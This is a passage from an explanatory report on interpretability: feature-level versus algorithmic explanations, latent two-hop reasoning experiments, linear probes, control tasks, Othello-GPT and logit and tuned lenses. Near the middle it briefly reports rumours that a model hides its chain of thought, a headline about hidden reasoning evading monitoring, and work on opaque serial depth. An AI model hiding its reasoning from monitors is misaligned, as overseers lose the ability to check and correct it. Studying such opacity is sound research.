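# Explaining How Deep Networks Reason, Compared with Feature-Level Interpretability

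## What there is to explain, and at which level

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that determine this arithmetic are called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes down how the network should translate a sentence or choose a chess move, so interpretability research tries to work out afterwards how the network does it.

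Researchers can read every weight in a deep network, repeat a run exactly and change any number partway through. No biologist can do this with a living cell, yet researchers still do not fully understand how these networks work. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, knowing all the parts is not the same as understanding the system. For example, a printout of every multiplication would be correct but would not help anyone understand the network.

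A shorter account would help, and it can take two forms. A feature-level explanation consists of individual properties that the network represents and the connections between them, while a high-level explanation consists of the steps of a process, such as "find the state, then find its capital".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably first work out that the state is Texas. The word Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the text alone doesn't show whether the model computed a similar intermediate step or simply memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

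### How a transformer computes

Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how transformers work, but a reader needs only the outline to follow this report.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the Dallas prompt becomes ten tokens and a start marker, as shown on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models. A lookup table then supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The model keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer changes that vector only by adding to it. The vector may be hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according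 to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Each layer makes two additions. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$. Then, leaving out a rescaling step,

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The important difference, shown in the brackets, is that the attention term depends on the current position and all earlier ones, while the MLP term depends only on the current position.

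Attention heads carry out the first line, with several working in parallel in each layer. A head assigns a weight to every position up to and including the current one, with the weights summing to one. It then extracts information from each of these positions and adds the weighted sum to the current position. Heads are how information moves between positions, so the model can use the word "Dallas" at the final token, "is", only because some head has carried information there from "Dallas".

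The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector that adds more of its output vector when the pattern matches better.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Because each head and MLP adds its output to the vector, the final score for "Austin" is a sum of their direct contributions (again ignoring the rescaling). This makes the model easier to analyze, but the sum doesn't show indirect effects. An early head may affect the score mostly through how later layers use its output.

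### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer and position while processing an input, and these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own. One example is the residual stream at the token "Dallas" after the tenth of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

A feature is a property of the input or context that the network represents, and the usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The stock example comes from the vectors that language systems assign to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. On this assumption an activation is a sum

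$$x = a_1 W_1 + a_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $W_1$ is the direction of the first feature and $a_1$ is how strongly that feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make this picture explicit and admit that "feature" is hard to define. They consider three definitions and work with the third, on which a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. They call it slightly circular. The idea of one direction per feature has exceptions too: *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

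In language models, neurons that stand for a single feature seem to be rare, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so an active feature also registers faintly as its neighbours, but this interference is tolerable if features seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces have room for many more features with little interference,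 since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carried over to real networks.

Because of superposition, researchers who study features rarely read neurons directly. They more often use a second network, either a sparse autoencoder or a relative of one, to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary.

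Features and components work in combination. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit as a minimal part of the network's computation responsible for a given task. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) summarises a much-cited example, in which the model has to supply "Mary" to complete a sentence where John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. Some attention heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy a name from earlier in the text to the output. Small changes of syntax break this circuit.

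### What counts as a reasoning process

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces one token. To write a longer text, the model adds that token to the input and runs again. In a chain of thought, the model uses this loop to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and later passes can draw on those steps. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), this helps because the written text gives the model more information to use and the extra passes give it more computation. Whether the written steps match the process that produced the answer is a separate question, known as faithfulness.

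In the Dallas case, the model answered "Austin" without writing any steps, so if Texas played a part, it did so as a pattern of activation within the forward pass. The number of such steps is limited, because a step that needs the result of an earlier one must happen in a later layer, and the model has a finite number of layers.

From here on, a reasoning process means a sequence of intermediates, which are values that appear in neither the input nor the output. Each intermediate is computed from the input or from earlier intermediates, and is used by later ones or by the output. In the Dallas example, the only candidate is the state, Texas. A network might represent Texas whenever Dallas comes up, because the two are associated, and still get "Austin" from a memorised link. Texas would then not be a step in the reasoning, because the network didn't use it to produce the answer.

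The definition does not involve experience or understanding. A pocket calculator meets it by computing 3 × 4 as a step in computing 2 + 3 × 4.

### Marr's three levels

The question "How does it work?" is ambiguous, and the standard way to separate its meanings comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Using a cash register as his example, Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and procedure it uses to solve that problem (the algorithmic level), and the physical means that carry out the procedure (the implementation level).

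| Level | Cash register | The Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adds prices, so the order of the items makes no difference to the total | Names the capital of the state that contains a given city |
| Algorithmic | Writes prices in decimal digits and adds from the right, carrying | Finds the state, then finds its capital |
| Implementation | Cogs in an old machine, silicon in a new one | Particular heads, neurons and weights |

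An answer at one level does not settle the next. Many procedures add correctly, and a mechanical and an electronic cash register can follow the same one. Griffiths and colleagues warn against concluding that a system applies a rule because its behaviour fits the rule, since a quite different mechanism may only approximate it. Ku and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by McCoy and colleagues, who asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to count the letters in a list. "It counts the letters" describes the task correctly but is a poor guess at the algorithm. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. If it counted one by one, 29 should be no harder than 30. But 30 is more common in written text, and McCoy and colleagues had predicted from the training objective, next-token prediction, that GPT-4 would do better when the answer was a common one.

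High-level explanations clearly belong at the algorithmic level, but it is less clear where feature-level explanations belong, because researchers draw the lines between levels differently. Ku and colleagues, by analogy with neuroscience, put circuits, sparse autoencoders and the geometry of activations at the implementation level, and for the algorithmic level they rely on behaviour (error patterns, similarity judgements and word associations). *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also draws on neuroscience, but it classes population geometry, and models that decode information from activations, as algorithmic methods, and keeps the implementation level for methods like measuring single-neuron selectivity and causally manipulating circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the implementation level as the matrix multiplication and the chips that perform it. They think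 there is almost nothing left to find out about these, so whatever interpretability discovers must belong to a higher level.

Much of this disagreement goes away if we divide Marr's middle level into representation and algorithm. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) separates the study of representations, which it calls semantic interpretation, from the study of the algorithms that operate on them. Labeling a feature "Texas" is a claim about what an activation represents, while giving the feature's layer, direction and connecting weights describes its implementation. A feature-level explanation does both, and can do so very thoroughly without stating the algorithm.

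A more basic objection, which Ku and colleagues concede, is that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. According to *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), Marr was inspired by the digital computer, which engineers design to conform exactly to an algorithmic description. One can read a computer's program without looking at the chip, but a trained network has no separate program to read, and changing its weights changes both the procedure and its implementation. A network is also a computational architecture rather than a piece of hardware, as *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) stresses, and another architecture can run on it. "Implementation" is therefore a relative term: features implement the step "find the state", neurons implement the features, and chips implement the neurons.

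The objection counts against the idea that there are exactly three levels with firm borders. But some descriptions are still more abstract than others, and mixing them up can cause confusion. For example, researchers had disagreed about whether different small networks trained to add on a clock face (where 9 + 5 makes 2) learn the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to comparisons at different levels. The circuits differ from network to network, but a more abstract description fits them all.

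Part of the objection still holds as a warning. Unlike a cash register, which engineers build to follow a particular algorithm, a trained network comes with no guarantee that it follows any procedure short enough to state. It may follow one only approximately, only on some inputs, or alongside other processes.

### One prompt, two explanations

Both kinds of explanation exist for the Dallas prompt, and they are very different. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses Gemma-2-2B and a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features. Keeping only the features with the most influence on the answer left 1,182 features for a ten-token prompt.

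One example entry is feature 74108 in layer 20, which is weakly active on the word "is" at the end of the prompt. Birardi and Paulo labelled it as a feature that promotes saying "capital" because, in other sentences, it was most active on words, such as "the" and "as", that came just before "capital". From this prompt alone, it would seem to be a detector of "is". A full feature-level explanation consists of a thousand such entries and the connections between them.

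The high-level explanation is one line: the network finds the state that contains Dallas, which is Texas, and then finds the capital of Texas.

Summaries of the feature list fall between the two. Birardi and Paulo's program sorted 458 of the 1,182 features into eight named groups, among them "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". A person who annotated the same prompt by hand used 21 features in five groups. These summaries are shorter but incomplete. By Birardi and Paulo's measure, 53% of the influence from input to output passes through the features in the eight groups, and 30% through those in the five.

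The feature list is the better guide to what happened in this particular run. It gives the properties the network represented, the token at which each was active, and the places where an experimenter could intervene. It can also reveal things nobody thought to ask about. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The one-line explanation is true but leaves out the shortcut.

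The list is a bad guide to other runs because it belongs to one prompt, and a reader who replaces Dallas with Oakland needs a new list. The one-line explanation already covers Oakland, where the state should be California and the answer Sacramento. It also predicts what should happen in cases that never arise in ordinary use. If the network gets the capital from the state, then replacing its representation of Texas with that of California, while the prompt still reads "Dallas", should change the answer to Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues made this replacement, and the answer changed as predicted. A wrong answer can also indicate which step failed, since an error about the state should produce the capital of the wrong state, while an error in the second step should produce another city in the right state.

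But the single line doesn't show where in the network this happens. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires a satisfactory explanation to include both the "what", a high-level algorithm that tracks the network's internal computation as well as its behaviour, and the "where", a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. For the Dallas prompt, the "where" would identify the layers and token positions that hold the US state, and which activation patterns there count as Texas or California.

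## Stating a claim about reasoning so that it can fail

To test a claim about reasoning, a researcher first has to state it so that some result could contradict it. "The model reasons about geography" is too vague, because it would fit the answer "Houston" as well as Claude's actual answer, "Austin". A researcher could state a testable claim about the Dallas prompt as follows.

1. Name the variables. Here they are the city $c$, the state $s$ and the capital $k$. The state is the only intermediate.
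2. Give their order, meaning what the network computes from what. The claim is that $s = \text{state}(c)$ and then $k = \text{capital}(s)$.
3. Choose the inputs that the claim covers, such as all prompts of the form "the capital of the state containing X is", where X is an American city.
4. Write down a result that would refute the claim. If an experimenter replaces the network's representation of Texas with that of California and the answer is still "Austin", the network did not get the capital from the state.

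The third step usually needs a further condition. A model that can't identify which state Dallas is in will fail, but that failure isn't evidence about how it combines facts. Researchers ask about each fact separately and keep only the combined questions for which the model answers both correctly. They call each fact a hop and the combined question a two-hop question. The bridge entity is the intermediate that links the two facts.

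### Three hypotheses about Dallas

The main alternative to this claim is a stored association. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so the network could have learned a direct link $k = g(c)$, where $g$ works like a table of cities and capitals. For every city in the table, $g(c) = \text{capital}(\text{state}(c))$, so testing the network on those cities can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Their predictions differ only for cities missing from the table, or when someone changes $s$ without changing $c$.

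A third possibility is that both processes run in parallel and each adds to the score for "Austin". More generally, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) think a single algorithm is unlikely to govern a language model's predictions outside very controlled settings, and that several pathways may contribute, from simple word co-occurrence to reasoning in steps.

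| Hypothesis | Texas replaced internally by California | City and capital never together in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Finds Texas, then its capital | "Sacramento" | Right, if the model knows both facts and can combine them |
| Stored association from Dallas to Austin | "Austin", as before | No better than guessing |
| Both in parallel | "Sacramento" gains on "Austin", and the stronger path wins | Right less often than for familiar pairs, but better than guessing |

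The parallel hypothesis is the hardest to refute, because almost any mixed result fits it. A researcher who favours it should predict in advance how often the replacement will change the answer, for example for at least eight cities in ten. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues found both paths, the replacement produced "Sacramento", so on that prompt the path through the state was strong enough to determine the answer.

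### What behaviour alone can settle

Replacing Texas requires access to the model's activations, but the test in the last column only requires asking the model a question. If a model gives the right capital for a town that never appeared in the same text as that capital, it can't have stored the link, so it must have combined facts.

This only works if guessing is unlikely to succeed. A model that answers "Austin" for every town with a Spanish name will sometimes be right, so the researcher needs to know how often the best available guess would succeed. Finding pairs that never occur together is also difficult because, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, it is hard to filter documents at the scale of the text used to train a large model.

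A model that works out the state capital for an obscure village may still answer the Dallas question from a stored association. Its behaviour also doesn't show where in the network the state is represented.

Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because different internal failures can produce the same one. Models often answer both single questions correctly but get the combined question wrong, which researchers call the compositionality gap. One possible cause is that the model never finds the intermediate answer. Another is that it finds the answer but its later layers fail to use it, which happened often in earlier work cited by *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

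### The experiments of 2024

Yang and colleagues studied the internals of Meta's 2023 LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They used 45,595 prompts built from real facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first hop, they compared this prompt with one about a different song, such as "Thriller". They took the activation at the end of the song's title and converted it into vocabulary scores with the matrix that the model normally applies after its last layer. At the best layer, naming the right song raised the score for the first token of "Stevie Wonder" in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

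For the second hop, they shifted the activation in the direction that raised this score and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so larger models were no better at using the intermediate entity, although they were better at finding it.

Both tests succeeded together on 46% of prompts in the smallest model and 45% in the largest. Yang and colleagues compare this with 25%, the chance that two coin tosses both come up heads, and call the evidence moderate. A stricter baseline is the rate expected if the two results were independent, which for the smallest model is about 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%. The average therefore gives little reason to think that the hops work together.

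The averages combine very different results for different types of prompt, though. The prompts fall into 52 types, and for 12 of these both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts in the largest model. One type that had high success rates at every model size asks for the national anthem of the country that a given president leads.

Because these were real facts, the models could have read many of the combined answers in training. According to Balesni and colleagues, Yang and others later found that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on such questions without writing out intermediate steps.

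Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their study, first released as *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained four models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3 8B, on 693 fictional chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine two facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts and then had to answer the combined question, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

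All four models did well above chance when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the model gave the right city no higher probability than a random one.

One possible explanation is that the network stored the facts in the wrong order. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it has already passed the layer it needs by the time it finds Hay. But if facts are stored in random layers, about half of the chains should be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed.

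The result changed when only one of the two facts was invented. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the claim that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked about that language's creator or release year without naming it. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the new facts, about 65% of those about the real facts, and roughly 20% of those that combined the two. No training text had linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so a stored association can't explain the correct answers to the combined questions.

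That is good evidence that the model can combine two facts without writing anything down. It also suggests that the model did so unreliably, since two dependable lookups in a row would have given about 64%.

Models also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is harder to interpret because, as Balesni and colleagues note, a model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, which is again a stored association.

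### How much current models do without written steps

The 2024 results are now out of date. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on chains of real but unrelated facts. A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86 and radon is element 86, but few texts would connect the two. Greenblatt also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would succeed less than 5% of the time.

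The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 (2025) got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) got 60%. On three-hop questions the figures were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and with four hops every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts and got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could write out its reasoning, so missing knowledge was not the main problem.

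The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions. The numbers contain nothing useful, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns written reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response that contained some as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the result.

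Models have since improved a great deal. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on mathematics problems that models solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

Small models can still fail at very simple versions of the task. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asks for a birth year. The model doesn't need to remember any facts, and a random guess is right a third of the time. Among models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and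 adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. By contrast, Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three hops in Greenblatt's tests when the prompt contained tables of the facts and repeated the problem.

"Without written steps" also needs a definition, because a model may run through the same layers more than once before it writes anything. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that Astra runs through some of its layers repeatedly and that it hides its chain of thought. If the rumour about repeated layers is true, Astra can take more steps in sequence than its number of layers suggests. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a more careful measure from Google DeepMind, which is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people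 can interpret, such as written text. A claim about unwritten reasoning is easier to test if it states this length.

### Common mistakes in framing a claim

Some claims about reasoning use a process word too vague to predict anything. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao suggested that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Almost any result could fit "struggle," but Gao tied it to whether a model would be able, by 2026, to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro this question 128 times each, and both answered correctly every time. Gao's prediction was useful because it was specific enough for this result to show clearly that it was wrong.

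Other claims are broader than the prompts used to test them can support. Balesni and colleagues' first experiment showed only that language models failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents without writing out the steps, not that they can never combine facts this way. Percentages can also be applied too broadly. When Greenblatt switched to facts that seemed more familiar, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, so neither model has a single rate that holds for all two-hop questions.

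A subtler mistake is to choose an algorithm because people would use it. Yang and colleagues selected prompts that a person can complete in two hops, then looked for those hops in the model. This is a reasonable start, but the network may solve the prompts differently. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that the hops occur across the layers in the order a person would take them.

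A network could answer the Dallas question in a less human way, by adding up scores. The word "capital" could raise the scores of all capitals, while "Dallas", through Texas, raises the scores of everything Texan. Austin would score highest because it gets both increases. Such a network would represent Texas and use it, and replacing Texas with California would still produce "Sacramento", even though the network never looks up the capital of a state.

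The order of the steps could help distinguish these accounts. If the network looks up the capital from the state, then replacing the representation of Texas after the lookup layers should not change the answer from "Austin". If that representation directly raises the output score for "Austin", a late replacement could still change the answer.

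## Looking for intermediate steps with probes and lenses

Researchers must find a network's representation of Texas before they can replace it, and they mostly use probes and lenses to do this. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from activations, while a lens is a fixed map that turns an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has computed the state by the last word of the Dallas prompt, "is". The researcher writes the same prompt for several hundred American cities, runs the model on each, and saves the activation at "is" after a particular layer. The researcher then labels each activation with the city's state.

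The researcher then sets aside about a fifth of the cities for testing and fits the probe to the rest. A linear probe has the form

$$p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $A$ is a matrix with one row per state, $b$ holds one constant per state, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Fitting adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the right states get high probabilities, and leaves the model's own weights alone. The row for Texas is a direction in activation space, and the further an activation points that way, the higher its score for Texas.

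Holding out whole cities is important because a probe trained and tested on differently worded Dallas prompts could learn that Dallas goes with Texas. It would then score well even if the network represented only the city's name. To classify a held-out city like Lubbock correctly, the probe has to use something that the activations for Texan cities have in common.

A probe's score of 80% means little until the researcher compares it with baselines. One baseline is to always guess the most common U.S. state. Another is to use the same probe on a network with random weights, which still preserves some information about the input. A third is to predict the state from the text alone, because city names contain clues (a "San" makes California or Texas more likely).

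Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the text baseline into a scale. The floor is the score that simple properties of the input already give, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is how much of the gap the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Some well-known results look weaker on this scale. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from LLaMA-2's activations. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone explained 61% of the variation in location, while the probes explained 88% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, so the models clearly added information beyond the spelling. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33%, and the probes explained 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger, so those scores are not evidence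 that the models contain a map of the city.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also learn too much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they created a control task with no grammar in it. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

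Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with a hidden layer could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's representations encode parts of speech. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

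Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that probes can identify individual words more easily from that layer.

A control task has to isolate the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success or failure from activations taken along a chain of thought. If later activations are more often labeled as successes, a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which left position as the only useful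 clue. The real probes beat the control probes by about 0.28 and 0.26 in two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

But selectivity depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one. If control accuracy depended only on how well the probe can memorise, it should have been the same for both networks.

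### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of probes to find an intermediate step involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc on the board.

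Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. The network's top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation couldn't explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opened on square C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

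The board is the natural candidate for an intermediate step, so Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a random network. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on a random network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

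They then tested whether the network used it. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the network continue. If the altered board had six legal moves, for example, they took the network's top six predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

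A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they had been trained on the wrong labels. When Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than "black" or "white", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

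In hindsight, this works because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the two clues to recover the colour, but a linear probe can't, because it only adds clues up and here one clue reverses the meaning of the other.

The new directions also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, about as many as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" vector to remove a disc gave an average of 0.02.

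Later work has mostly supported the finding. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear board representations appear even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

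Garg's floor can be used to judge which of the original results are evidence that the network tracks colour changes. A predictor given who placed each disc, but which never changes a disc's colour, gets 80% of squares right. Garg's linear probe for black and white got 74%, so it provides no evidence of this tracking. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99% against a floor of 81%, which covers 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

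Li and colleagues also trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games, and their best probe read more than 90% of its squares correctly. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts Vafa and colleagues' finding that this network doesn't consistently treat the same board as the same state. It may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to an identical position. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. A probe can therefore read a board accurately from a network that doesn't reliably use that board to produce its moves.

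### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe only answers the question that its labels pose. Lenses need no labels. The simplest, the logit lens, is the method that Yang and colleagues used to look for "Stevie Wonder" at the end of a song title. It applies the model's final matrix to an earlier activation:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the final matrix. This amounts to skipping all the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 using OpenAI's GPT-2.

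The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. This is roughly true in late layers but often false in early ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports cases in two families of open models, BLOOM and OPT, where the lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers.

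Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ translate the directions that layer $\ell$ uses into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues train them to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The trained lens predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens does at every depth.

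This training objective is a problem for finding intermediate steps. Suppose an activation halfway through the network represents Mars, on the way to the answer "red". The model will not output "Mars", so a lens that ranks "Mars" first scores badly in training. If the activation contains enough information to predict "red", the lens scores better by ranking "red" first.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question with these two steps, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but before the 58% point it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the tuned lens recovered fewer of the steps than the logit lens. On two sets it recovered almost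 none, probably because the next token there was only a full stop or a line break. The paper's own Jacobian lens, which uses an activation's average effect on present and later outputs, recovered the most.

The tuned lens is better for finding out what the model would answer if it stopped early, while the logit lens is better for finding an intermediate step such as Texas. Both can only name things that have their own token, so a state like New Hampshire might show up as "New", as "Hampshire" or not at all. Newer systems trained to describe activations in sentences don't have this limit.

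### What a readable intermediate shows

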